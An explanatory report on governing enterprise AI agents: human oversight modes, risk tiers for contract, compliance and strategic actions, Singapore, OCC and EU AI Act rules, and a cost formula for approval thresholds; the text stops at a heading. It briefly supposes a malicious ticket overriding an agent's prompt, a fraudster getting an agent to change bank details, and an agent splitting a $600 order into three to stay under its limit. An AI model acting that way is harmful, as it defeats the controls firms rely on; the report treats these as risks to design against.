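# Oversight, evaluation and record-keeping for AI agents in enterprises, by type of decision

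## AI agents and the kinds of decision firms give them

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan steps and software tools to carry them out. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, finds no consensus on a definition, but says that agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps towards a goal set by a user. Firms use agents to process insurance claims, help with personnel work and diagnose faults in computer systems.

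The work firms give AI agents includes contract actions, compliance responses and long-horizon strategic support. A contract action creates, changes, renews, performs or ends a commitment to another party. A compliance response is an action taken to meet a legal or regulatory duty, such as closing a money-laundering alert or replying to a data request. Long-horizon strategic support is analysis, forecasts or recommendations for rare decisions whose results take months or years to appear. How a firm should test and monitor an agent depends a good deal on which of these jobs the agent is doing.

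### From request to committed order

Suppose a site manager writes, "Order 60 pairs of work gloves by the 14th." A chatbot can explain the purchasing procedure or draft an email, and the manager does the rest. A fixed workflow, such as an online form with rules behind it, can route the request to the right approver and create the order, but it can only follow the steps its programmers defined, so it stops if the supplier's price is in an email attachment. An agent can work out the steps from the request itself.

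An agent starts from instructions. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) includes a written procedure that an agent can follow: confirm that the expense is under $250, ask the manager of the purchasing department for approval, then go on to the purchase order. The procedure does not cover more expensive purchases. The model uses the request and the procedure to produce a plan, and then a tool call, which is a structured message that specifies a piece of software and its inputs (here, a search for glove quotes). The surrounding software, not the model, searches the database and returns the result to the model, which produces the next call, and so on until the task ends.

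An agent can easily make mistakes when it searches for information. In the test tasks of *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent choosing a supplier for one purchase order receives eight quotes in random order: the current approved quote from each of four suppliers, two superseded quotes, a cheaper draft, and an approved quote for a different purchase. Say the approved price for the gloves is $3.90 a pair plus $12 shipping, or $246 in all, and the draft price is $3.40, or $216 in all. An agent that picks the draft places an order at a price the supplier never confirmed. The $250 limit does not prevent this mistake, because both totals are below it.

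Next the agent writes a draft order into the firm's enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the software that holds its orders, stock and invoices. A clerk can still delete the draft without anyone outside the firm knowing. The agent then sends the order to the supplier with one more tool call, which is technically much like its first. Once the supplier accepts, the firm owes money, and cancelling depends on the contract's terms or the supplier's goodwill.

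IMDA separates two things that a firm can adjust. An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which its tools and permissions determine. Its autonomy is how far it chooses its own way towards the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. A glove-buying agent that can read quotes but has no tool for sending orders cannot commit the firm to a purchase, however freely it plans. An agent with that tool can do more damage, even if a strict procedure gives it less autonomy.

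### Evaluation, oversight and traceability

Evaluation means measuring how well an agent performs, on test tasks before release or on real work afterwards. *Anchor* (2026) describes ERP-Bench, a set of tasks in which agents work in Odoo, a commercial ERP system. The grader scores the final state of the records, not the steps that led there, and checks that the agent left unrelated records alone. For the gloves, that would mean the right supplier, price and quantity, and no change to anyone else's order. Such a test is possible for a glove order but not for a plan to enter a new market, because someone has to know the right final state, or at least the conditions it must satisfy.

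Oversight is a job that a firm assigns to people. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), following earlier research, describes it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people who oversee systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

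Traceability is the ability to reconstruct a decision afterwards, including the evidence for it and the authority behind it. The stored evidence about one decision is its decision record. For the gloves, the record would hold the request, the quotes as the agent received them, the approver's name and the order. Without the quotes, an auditor would see only the $216 price, which looks good. The European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out a duty for high-risk systems to allow automatic logging for traceability. That duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

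People can oversee an agent at different points. Under prior approval, often called human-in-the-loop, a person must agree before the agent acts. Under live supervision, or human-on-the-loop, a person watches the agent act and can stop it. Under sampled review, a person checks a selection of completed actions.

Terms such as "human in the loop" are imprecise, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a causal test instead, namely whether the decision would have been made without the person. If it would not, the person is a gate. If the output appears by default and the person can only stop or change it, the person is a switch. When the purchasing manager is on holiday, an order for gloves that needs the manager's approval is not placed, but one the manager can only stop or change goes out. Baum and Laux treat the two roles as different in kind, whereas an older scale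 of automation levels puts "the computer acts if the human approves" only one level below "the human has a limited time to veto".

Their test also helps with real designs. In *Flowr* (2026), a system for supermarket purchasing, one agent drafts purchase orders and passes them to another to send, while a person receives them for review and approval. If the second agent waits for the person's approval, this is prior approval. If it does not, the person is supervising live and has very little time to intervene when an order takes a second to send. Live supervision needs a gap between an action and its effect, which a firm can create by holding orders for an hour.

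Sampled review comes too late to change the order under review, but, as Baum and Laux point out, it corrects later behaviour, for example through new settings. If a batch is held until somebody has looked at it, the reviewer can still stop it. Baum and Laux also describe control in advance, where people set the agent's limits before it runs and revise them based on what it does. An approval threshold, beyond which an agent's action needs a person's approval, is one such limit. The $250 limit in the glove procedure is a cruder control of this kind.

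Few firms can have a person approve everything an agent does, and approval is less useful when the approver pays less attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of actions, and recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Some existing practice is similar. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of "loops", specifications that keep a coding agent working without step-by-step prompting. Human approval appears in 36% of them, mostly where actions are destructive, financial or external, or affect live systems.

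### Operational and strategic decisions

Management scholars were classifying decisions long before AI agents existed. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Herbert Simon called decisions programmed to the extent that they are repetitive and have a definite procedure for handling them, and non-programmed to the extent that they are novel, unstructured and consequential. He treated the two types as ends of a continuum. In *Planning and Control Systems* (1965), Robert Anthony classified managerial work by its purpose. Strategic planning is deciding on an organisation's objectives and the resources and policies for reaching them. Operational control is making sure that staff carry out specific tasks effectively and efficiently. In management control, which lies between the two, managers make sure that the organisation uses its resources well.

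*A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Scott Morton, 1971) combined the two in a grid, with Anthony's purposes along one side and Simon's scale, renamed structured and unstructured, along the other. A decision's purpose does not determine how structured it is. Reordering stock is operational and structured. Scheduling jobs across the machines in a workshop is also operational, but in 1971 no good automatic method existed for it. Choosing an oil company's mix of tankers and pipelines is strategic and largely a matter of calculation, while mergers are strategic and unstructured. A problem counts as fully structured only if rules exist for noticing it, generating options and choosing among them.

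Gorry and Scott Morton expected the line between structured and unstructured decisions to move. Stock reordering had once occupied well-paid middle managers, and then passed to a formula that did better on average for standard items. Anyone could check an order against the formula. Language models move the line differently, because they can produce a plausible answer to a question that nobody has reduced to rules. *Flowr* gives a model a task of this kind, weighing suppliers' quality and reliability against their prices, which used to take procurement staff considerable effort. A firm can now automate a decision without first structuring it, so an agent's ability to make a decision is not evidence that anyone can check it.

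For control purposes, an operational decision is a recurring decision within set policy whose result someone can usually check within days or months. Contract actions and compliance responses are both operational, though they differ in important ways. The entries below describe typical cases.

| | Contract actions | Compliance responses | Long-horizon strategic support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Daily to monthly | Daily in large firms, otherwise as duties arise | A few times a year |
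| Time to feedback | Days to months, at delivery, invoice or renewal | Weeks if someone complains; a missed offence may stay hidden for years | Months to years |
| Reversibility | Easy before sending; afterwards it depends on the other party or the contract | Staff can reopen an alert, but cannot recall disclosed data | Easy until leaders act on the advice, often very hard afterwards |
| Correct answer | Usually, for price, quantity and policy; less so in negotiation | Often, with judgement at the margins | Rarely at the time of the decision |
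| Who bears the loss | The firm, sometimes the other party | The firm, and customers or the public | Owners, employees and others who depend on the firm |

Mistakes in compliance decisions can be hard to detect. A wrong glove order is discovered when the box or the invoice arrives, but a money-laundering alert that an agent wrongly closes may leave no sign until an investigator comes across the account. A low count of known errors is therefore weak evidence that the agent works well. Decisions within each column also vary widely. A $200 subscription and a ten-year lease are both contract actions, which is a reason to sort individual actions into risk tiers, classes that share the same limits and controls.

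Agents used for strategic support do not normally commit the firm to anything, so their bad advice does damage when people follow it. The consultancy BCG, which sells such a product, distinguishes "execution agents", which automate operational tasks, from "decision agents", which assemble evidence, test scenarios and make recommendations to executives on, for example, market entry or capital allocation. Fewer than one-fifth of leaders in BCG's 2026 survey of some 2,400 executives ranked decision making among their top priorities for AI investment.

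### How firms run agents in practice

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, give the most detailed account of agents in use. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in full production and six in pilot, and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Their main survey results come from the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot.

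These agents have limited autonomy. Of the deployed systems, 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the sequence of work in advance. One insurance agent always goes through coverage lookup, medical necessity review and risk identification, and chooses only how to complete each one. The study also found that 74% rely mainly on human evaluation, and that 75% of teams don't use formal benchmarks (sets of tasks with expected outputs), relying instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions.

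The interviews suggest the reason is that few agents' work can be checked quickly. Compilers and test suites make this possible for coding agents, but the insurance team learns of mistakes only later, from financial losses or delays to patients' approvals. Some teams use a form of sampled review in which a second model scores each answer, the low-scoring answers go to experts, and people check a random share of the rest.

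Sixty respondents answered the question about steps, but only 31 answered the one about evaluation. Those 31 could choose several methods, and 52% chose a model as judge. The 74% is therefore the share that uses human checking at all, and the question doesn't support the word "mainly". Even with random sampling, 31 answers would leave a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The 75% is 15 of the 20 interviewed teams.

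The sampling was also not random. The researchers started with interviews in their professional network and expanded from there, and they distributed the survey through agent-building events, an online course and social media. Most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas. The main results cover only systems that reached production or pilot, so they cannot show that short runs and human checks got those systems to that stage, since failed projects may have used the same methods. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of prevalence.

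Their interviewees were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, since overtaken by newer ones, so the ten-step figure may already be out of date. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) has later data, from one supplier's customers. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the longest uninterrupted runs (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, although the median run stayed at around 45 seconds. New users let the agent work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. This looks like a shift from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works. Across nearly a million tool calls from a wider range of customers, 73% appeared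 to have some form of human involvement and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These two figures come from a Claude model that classified each call individually, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started by default in a mode where an automated check, instead of a person, reviews each action and blocks risky ones, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission prompts bypassed. Enterprise customers had to opt in to this mode, and in October Anthropic promised to notify their administrators before changing this.

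There is less evidence outside coding, and most of it comes from vendors. Fortune (2025) reported on a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, sponsored by the automation firm Workato and Amazon Web Services. In that survey, 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core processes on their own, and 43% of respondents trusted them only with limited or routine operational tasks. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) cites a 2026 survey by Dynatrace, a seller of monitoring software, in which people verified 69% of agents' decisions. Neither survey repeated the question about steps, so they give no growth rate for autonomy in purchasing, compliance or planning. Anthropic measured growth in software work, where a failing test can expose a mistake within minutes.

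## Sorting decisions by consequence and by the rules that apply

Firms do better to assign risk tiers to an agent's individual actions than to the agent as a whole. An agent that can draft a purchase order can usually send it too, so a single tier would either make a manager approve harmless drafts or let committed orders go out unchecked. To sort the actions, a firm can list what the agent can do, score each action for the harm an error would cause and the chance of catching it, look up the legal duties that apply, and assign a tier. Most of the scoring criteria below come from a company whose case appears in Singapore's framework for agentic AI. The full procedure is an illustration that nobody has tested in use.

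### Listing what an agent can do

The list should start from the agent's tools and permissions. A purchasing agent might be able to search quotes, write a draft order, send the order, cancel it, add a supplier to the firm's register and change a supplier's bank details. Few people would call changing bank details a purchasing decision, but a fraudster who persuades the agent to do it collects the payment for every later order from that supplier, whereas one bad glove order costs $246.

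One tool may need several entries. Sending an order to a supplier the firm has used for years is a different action from sending one to a supplier the agent added this morning. It also matters who is asking, because a password reset is routine for the account's owner but gives an impostor control of the account.

Some actions cause harm only when combined. An agent that may send orders under $250 without approval could fill a $600 request with three $200 orders, each within the limit. An agent that can read personnel files and send email outside the firm can leak an employee's salary, though each permission looks modest on its own. The list should include sequences that the firm would refuse if the agent proposed them as a single action.

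A list with hundreds of entries soon goes out of date. A firm can keep the list short by splitting an action into separate entries only where they might need different controls. The firm also has to review the list whenever it gives the agent a new tool, data source or model.

### The Singapore framework and the Dayos case

Singapore's IMDA published its voluntary framework in January 2026 and issued version 1.5 on 20 May. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the guidance has four parts: firms should assess and limit an agent's risks, make sure that people are meaningfully accountable, put technical controls and processes in place, and enable end users to use the agent responsibly. Version 1.5 added more than ten case studies from companies and government agencies. It also added advice on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and managing changes, since a small modification can have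 larger effects elsewhere in a complex system.

Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* includes a worked example of risk tiers, for an agent that Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, built to handle internal IT requests. Dayos assesses every type of ticket for severity of impact, reversibility and the feasibility of human oversight. Tier 1 covers actions of low severity that the company can fully reverse, such as password resets. The agent carries these out alone, and Dayos audits its actions every two weeks. Tier 2 covers actions of moderate severity and partial reversibility. The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but acts only with a person's approval. Tier 3 covers actions of high severity and limited reversibility, including changes to permissions, which the agent cannot make at all.

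A permission change counts as hard to reverse because an administrator can withdraw the permission in seconds but cannot recover files that somebody copied in the meantime. A firm can test reversibility by asking how much it could still undo by the time somebody noticed the mistake. Password resets look less safe on this test. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor may have read the mailbox long before an audit finds the error, up to two weeks later. Resets belong in tier 1 only if the software checks who is asking before the agent acts.

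A firm can bar an agent from an action by withholding the tool, or by providing the tool and telling the agent in the prompt not to use it. The prompt is much weaker, because the model may misread it or a malicious ticket may contain instructions that override it. Version 1.5 has guidance on choosing between structural or rule-based controls and controls that depend on a model or a prompt. For tier 3, a firm should prefer structural controls, such as withholding the tool.

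The Dayos case shows how a company can sort actions, but it is weaker evidence that sorting helps. Rajah & Tann's account includes no error rates, ticket volumes or comparison with an agent that ran without tiers. The collection also favours successes. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, invited case studies that show responsible deployment, so a firm whose agent had caused a serious loss would have had little reason to submit one.

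### Scoring six actions

Dayos's agent handles internal requests, so the company could leave out a criterion for people outside the firm. Contract actions and compliance responses affect suppliers, customers and the public, who have no say in how the firm supervises its agent and may not know it has one. The scales below add a fourth criterion for these outside groups.

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
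|---|---|---|---|
| Severity for the firm | A team's budget absorbs the loss | A senior manager has to explain the loss | The loss shows in the annual results or puts a licence at risk |
| Reversibility once somebody notices | The firm can undo it alone | Undoing it takes money or another party's consent | Nobody can undo it |
| Effect on outsiders | None, or trivial | It costs them money or time | It affects a person's rights, livelihood or private data |
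| Feasibility of oversight | A reviewer can check it against a record in minutes | An expert can check it, using some judgement | Nobody can tell at the time whether it is right |

The scores then determine which of three tiers a decision falls into. Tier 1 decisions get sampled review and tier 2 decisions need prior approval. In tier 3, the agent has no tool for the action and a person does it, perhaps with material the agent has prepared. A firm that can delay actions could add a tier for live supervision between tiers 1 and 2.

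An action belongs in tier 3 if it scores 3 for oversight and 3 for either severity or outsiders, because approval gives little protection when the approver cannot recognise an error. A person who does the work may also get it wrong, but has at least had to think it through and can answer for it. Of the remaining actions, those that score 3 for severity, reversibility or outsiders go into tier 2, as do those with two or more scores of at least 2. Everything else goes into tier 1.

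| Action | Kind | Severity | Reversibility | Outsiders | Oversight | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a $246 glove order to an approved supplier | Contract | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Renew a warehouse lease for five years at $20,000 a month | Contract | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Close a money-laundering alert as a false alarm | Compliance | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Send a former customer a copy of their account history | Compliance | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
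| Add competitors' published prices to a paper on entering a new market | Strategic | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommend which of two plants to close | Strategic | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The lease scores 3 for severity because it commits the firm to $1.2 million, and 2 for reversibility because the firm could leave only by paying or getting the landlord's consent. The money-laundering alert scores 3 for reversibility because the money has probably moved on by the time anyone reopens the file. The account history is easy to check, since a reviewer only has to compare the file with the requester's identity, but it still needs approval because the firm cannot take the data back from a stranger.

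The two strategic actions are at opposite ends of the scale. A wrong competitor price could skew the case for entering the market, but anyone can compare it with the published price list before the board meets. The plant recommendation can't be checked this way. It is scored as if the board will follow it, though one could argue for lower scores because the board is free to reject it. Under tier 3, the agent can still collect each plant's costs, orders and repair bills, which are tier 1 or tier 2 actions, and a named executive then weighs them and signs the recommendation.

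A different rule would give different tiers from the same scores. Dayos bars its agent from actions that combine high severity with limited reversibility. Under that rule, an agent could not close money-laundering alerts, even with approval. The account history does not fit clearly into any of Dayos's tiers, because its severity is moderate but its effect is irreversible, and Dayos's tiers assume that severity and irreversibility rise together.

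### Guidance for US bank examiners

Banks were sorting models by risk long before they had agents, partly because US supervisors issued guidance on the subject in 2011. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly replaced that guidance. The OCC published the new text as *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Reserve published it as SR 26-2. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates, which excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. The agencies also left generative and agentic AI out of scope, on the grounds that both are novel and changing fast.

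The exclusion can cover some of the systems in a department and not others. The guidance applies to a statistical model that scores transactions and raises money-laundering alerts, but not to an agent that reads and closes those alerts, although a criminal benefits equally from an alert that never appears and one that the agent wrongly closes. In the same bulletin, the agencies withdrew their 2021 statement on models in anti-money-laundering systems and said they would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that this left bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. Most commentators read the exclusion as a sign that regulators were stepping back, according to American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*.

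On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for its examiners and announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54. "Super Intelligence", or SI, is the agency's new name for AI and does not mean that a system outperforms people. Citing a recent executive order, the OCC defines SI as the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential. The framework covers banks' everyday uses of AI, including credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service, and the OCC considers it more applicable to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance omits.

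A bank could apply stricter controls where an agent's failure or misuse could have more serious consequences. It may classify its uses of AI by those consequences, by the transfer of agency (roughly, how much of the deciding and acting it hands over) and by the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

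Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the factors a bank could consider for each use: the consequence of the decision, its reversibility, the impact on customers and finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance, the scope of permissions and interdependencies. Most of these fit under the four criteria above or affect the list of actions. Provenance, meaning where the model and its data came from, does not, and a firm that buys its agents may want to add it. The bank may also write down, before deployment and after any material change, what the agent is for and not for, who can invoke it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. That document would contain most of the information needed for the list of actions.

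Using the degree of human oversight to classify risk can be circular. Suppose a bank rates a lending agent as moderate risk because an officer approves every loan, then drops the approvals because its policy does not require them for moderate risks. The rating was right only while the officer was approving the loans. The bank can avoid this problem by scoring each action as if nobody were overseeing it, and then choosing the controls. The score can still include how feasible oversight is, since that depends on the action and not on who currently supervises it.

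The framework's third section gives a method for assigning risk tiers and defines the tiers. The OCC calls both illustrative, so a bank may use other tiers. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves and does not intend it to create enforceable standards. Examiners may use it to decide what to look at, and they should tailor their work to the bank's size, complexity and risk profile. The April guidance is also not binding, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

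Banks still have reason to read the framework, because it indicates what an examiner may ask about, including testing, vendors and the effects of automated decisions. A bank's legal obligations are the same whether an employee or an agent does the work, so the framework being optional does not excuse a bank whose agent wrongly closes an alert.

Many US banks may face a different set of tiers. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 the agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

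### The EU AI Act as a legal minimum

The EU's AI Act is binding law, so a low score in a firm's own scheme does not exempt the firm from it. Its main duties on oversight and logging apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its intended use falls under Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. In an ordinary firm, most agents that could count as high-risk would do so under Annex III.

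The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments now in force, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and the date for Annex I products to 2 August 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Trouble producing technical standards partly caused the delay. A system already on the EU market before December 2027 comes under the duties only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Firms often change an agent's model, tools and instructions, so relying on this exemption for long would be risky.

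The Act divides oversight between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, the firm that uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures suited to its risks, autonomy and context. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision in advance. Live supervision could be enough, provided the supervisor can actually disregard the output or stop the system, two of the abilities Article 14 calls for.

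The provider must build the system to record events automatically throughout its life. The records should help people identify risky situations and monitor how the system is working. Both provider and deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and for longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months may be too short for decisions that people could dispute years later.

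A firm that gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, also becomes a provider and takes on a provider's duties for that system, even if it sells nothing. A personnel department could do this by writing new instructions for the agent.

Most business purchasing is outside Annex III. Neither the glove order nor the $1.2 million lease renewal is a listed use, whatever the sum, so an agent that handles them is not high-risk under the Act. Contracts with individuals are more likely to be covered. The annex lists assessing a person's creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices for an individual's life or health insurance, choosing among job candidates, and deciding on promotion or dismissal. An agent that assesses applicants for consumer loans is therefore high-risk, even if the loans are only €2,000.

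Among compliance responses, the annex does not list replying to a data request or, going by its wording, closing a bank's own money-laundering alerts. The law enforcement entries cover systems that authorities use or that others use on their behalf, and the creditworthiness entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud. But an agent that watches a bank's traders for misconduct may well be covered, because the annex includes monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour.

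Long-horizon strategic support usually falls outside Annex III too, since forecasts and market studies do not involve decisions about particular people. The plant recommendation falls outside it as long as the agent only compares plants. If the agent also scores individual employees to help managers decide whom to dismiss, Annex III covers that scoring.

Systems in the listed areas are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption. Rajah & Tann describe two agents that the software company Workday uses in its own hiring. One helps screen and evaluate candidates, and the other schedules interviews. In the EU, it would be hard to argue that the screening agent is exempt, but the scheduling agent could plausibly count as procedural.

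As described, none of the six actions in the table is high-risk under the Act, so their tiers stay the same. The legal check is more useful for actions that look harmless to the firm. For example, an agent might draw up a warehouse rota and assign tasks according to how fast people have worked in the past. This would score 1 on every scale and go into tier 1, because a bad rota costs the firm little, a manager can change it, nobody outside the firm notices, and a supervisor can read it in a minute. But allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour is an Annex III use. From December 2027 the firm would have to assign a competent person to oversee the agent, keep its logs and tell the workers about it, even if the agent still issued rotas without prior approval. Other duties are already in force. For instance, EU data protection law limits solely automated decisions that significantly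 affect a person.

### Judgement in numerical form

A critic could object that the scores are opinions expressed as numbers. Two managers may disagree about whether a lease has a severity of 3, and a team that wants to automate its work has a reason to score low. Once the tier is in a table, people who did not take part in the scoring tend to treat it as an objective finding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors and regulators for a time treated AAA-rated corporate bonds and AAA-rated repackaged mortgage debt as equally safe, although their risks differed.

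Doing arithmetic with the scores makes the problem worse. An action that is severe and irreversible, but easy to oversee and harmless to outsiders, would total 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8, the same as an action that scores 2 on everything. Adding the scores assumes that easy oversight offsets irreversible harm, and that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 2 to 3. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) shows that a typical grid combining likelihood with severity can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When the more frequent hazards are the less severe ones, such a grid can do worse than chance.

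The rule for the six actions still loses information, even though it does not add scores. The lease and the plant closure both score 3 for severity, but closing the wrong plant could cost many times more than a mistake with the lease.

One reply is that a tier can be less precise than a measurement, because it is only used to pick one of three sets of controls. A firm without written tiers still makes this choice when someone in IT sets the agent's permissions, but nobody else sees the reasoning. If the scores are written down, a colleague can dispute one, and the firm can check whether the change would alter the tier. In the table above, raising any one score by a point moves the glove order or the competitor prices from tier 1 to tier 2. The account history stays in tier 2 whichever score changes by a point. For the lease, the alert and the plant closure, only the oversight score makes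 a difference. An oversight score of 3 would move the lease and the alert to tier 3, and a score of 2 would move the plant closure from tier 3 to tier 2.

So the managers can stop arguing about exactly how severe a bad lease would be and ask whether a reviewer would notice one. For many actions, the firm can test this by including known errors in the work its reviewers check and counting how many they find.

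The reply works best for contract actions. Their results come back within months, the firm can move an action to a stricter tier when losses show that it scored too low, and it can often replace the severity score with an expected loss in dollars. The reply is weaker for money-laundering alerts, where a low score leads to less checking, and less checking finds fewer errors, so the low score looks justified. Plant closures provide too few cases to learn from. For actions like these, a firm should lean towards the stricter tier when its scorers disagree, and somebody who does not benefit from the automation needs to sign the scores.

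## Calculating when an agent may act without approval

An approval threshold should be set where a review starts to save more than it costs. That point depends on how often the agent makes errors, what an uncorrected error costs, how many errors a reviewer catches and what each review costs. The scores in the previous section rest on judgement, but a firm can replace some of it with calculation when losses are in money and results come back reasonably fast.

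### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that an action contains an error, *L* the loss from an error that nobody corrects, *d* the catch rate (the share of errors a reviewer detects) and *c* the cost of one review. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss per action is *pL*. If a person reviews the action first, the firm pays *c*, and an error still gets through with probability *p*(1 − *d*), so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Review is the cheaper option when

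*pdL* > *c*

which puts the break-even loss at

*L\** = *c*/(*pd*).

Suppose a purchasing agent makes an error in 2% of its orders, a reviewer catches 70% of those errors, and each review takes half an hour and costs $35. Then *L\** = 35/(0.02 × 0.7) = $2,500. Over 1,000 orders, the firm would spend $35,000 on reviews and catch about 14 of 20 errors, so the reviews save money only if an average error costs more than $2,500.

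If the catch rate halves to 35%, perhaps because the reviewer is tired, the threshold doubles to $5,000. The agent's error rate and the cost of its errors are unchanged, but each review prevents less loss. For an order where an error would cost $4,000, the firm's expected cost with the better reviewer was $59, including the review. With the worse one, the cheapest option is to skip the review and accept an expected loss of $80. A firm whose threshold rises for this reason has a problem with its reviewing and should not trust the agent more.

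If the reviewer catches no errors, the formula would let the agent act alone however high the stakes, because it compares only acting alone with acting after a review. The firm can also bar the agent from taking the action, as tier 3 does when nobody can recognise an error at the time.

Other versions of the rule make different assumptions about the reviewer. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assumes the reviewer is always right, so an agent should act alone only if its chance of being correct is at least 1 − *c*/*L*. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) uses the error rate that remains after review, which can include errors the reviewer introduces. These errors can matter a lot when the agent is already fairly accurate. If the reviewer in the example also spoils 1% of correct orders, with the same loss each time,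 review cuts the error rate only from 2% to 1.58%, and the threshold rises to about $8,300. If the reviewer spoils 1.5% of correct orders, review does more harm than good.

### What the loss and the review cost include

*L* is the loss from an error, which can differ greatly from the contract's value. A mistaken $200,000 order may cost a few hundred dollars to correct if the supplier allows free cancellation for ten days and somebody notices in time. Changing a supplier's bank details has no contract value, but an error could send a $50,000 payment to a fraudster. For the $1.2 million warehouse lease, a wrong floor area and a missed break clause are both errors, but their costs are largely unrelated.

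*L* is also an average, so rare but expensive errors can account for most of it. If nine errors in ten cost $100 and the tenth costs $50,000, the average is $5,090. At the 2% error rate above, review is then worth its cost, even though most of the errors it catches are trivial. A firm that estimates *L* from a handful of past mistakes will probably have missed the expensive one. It should also count losses to customers and suppliers, or it will let the agent act without approval in cases where others bear most of the loss.

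The software that enforces a threshold can check an order's value but not the loss from a future error, so the firm has to convert the loss threshold into an order value. If past errors have cost about 10% of the order value, in restocking fees and staff time, a $2,500 loss corresponds to a $25,000 order. Actions such as changing bank details have no such ratio, so the firm needs a rule based on the type of action.

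The cost of a review includes more than the reviewer's pay. *Queue & AI* (2026) also counts the delay each review causes to everything behind it in the queue. If a $35 review also causes $15 of delay, the threshold in the example rises to about $3,600.

The catch rate also depends on the threshold. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as more actions arrive for approval. Lowering the threshold to $1,000 might double the number of reviews and make the reviewer worse at spotting the large errors that review is meant to catch. The firm therefore needs to measure *d* at the workload its threshold would create. Later sections explain how.

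When reviewers' time is fixed, they should start with the actions that have the largest expected saving, *pdL* − *c*, and stop when the saving reaches zero. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that this order minimises cost. It also proves that each extra review saves no more than the one before, so a second reviewer usually saves the firm less than the first.

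### Where the rule does not decide

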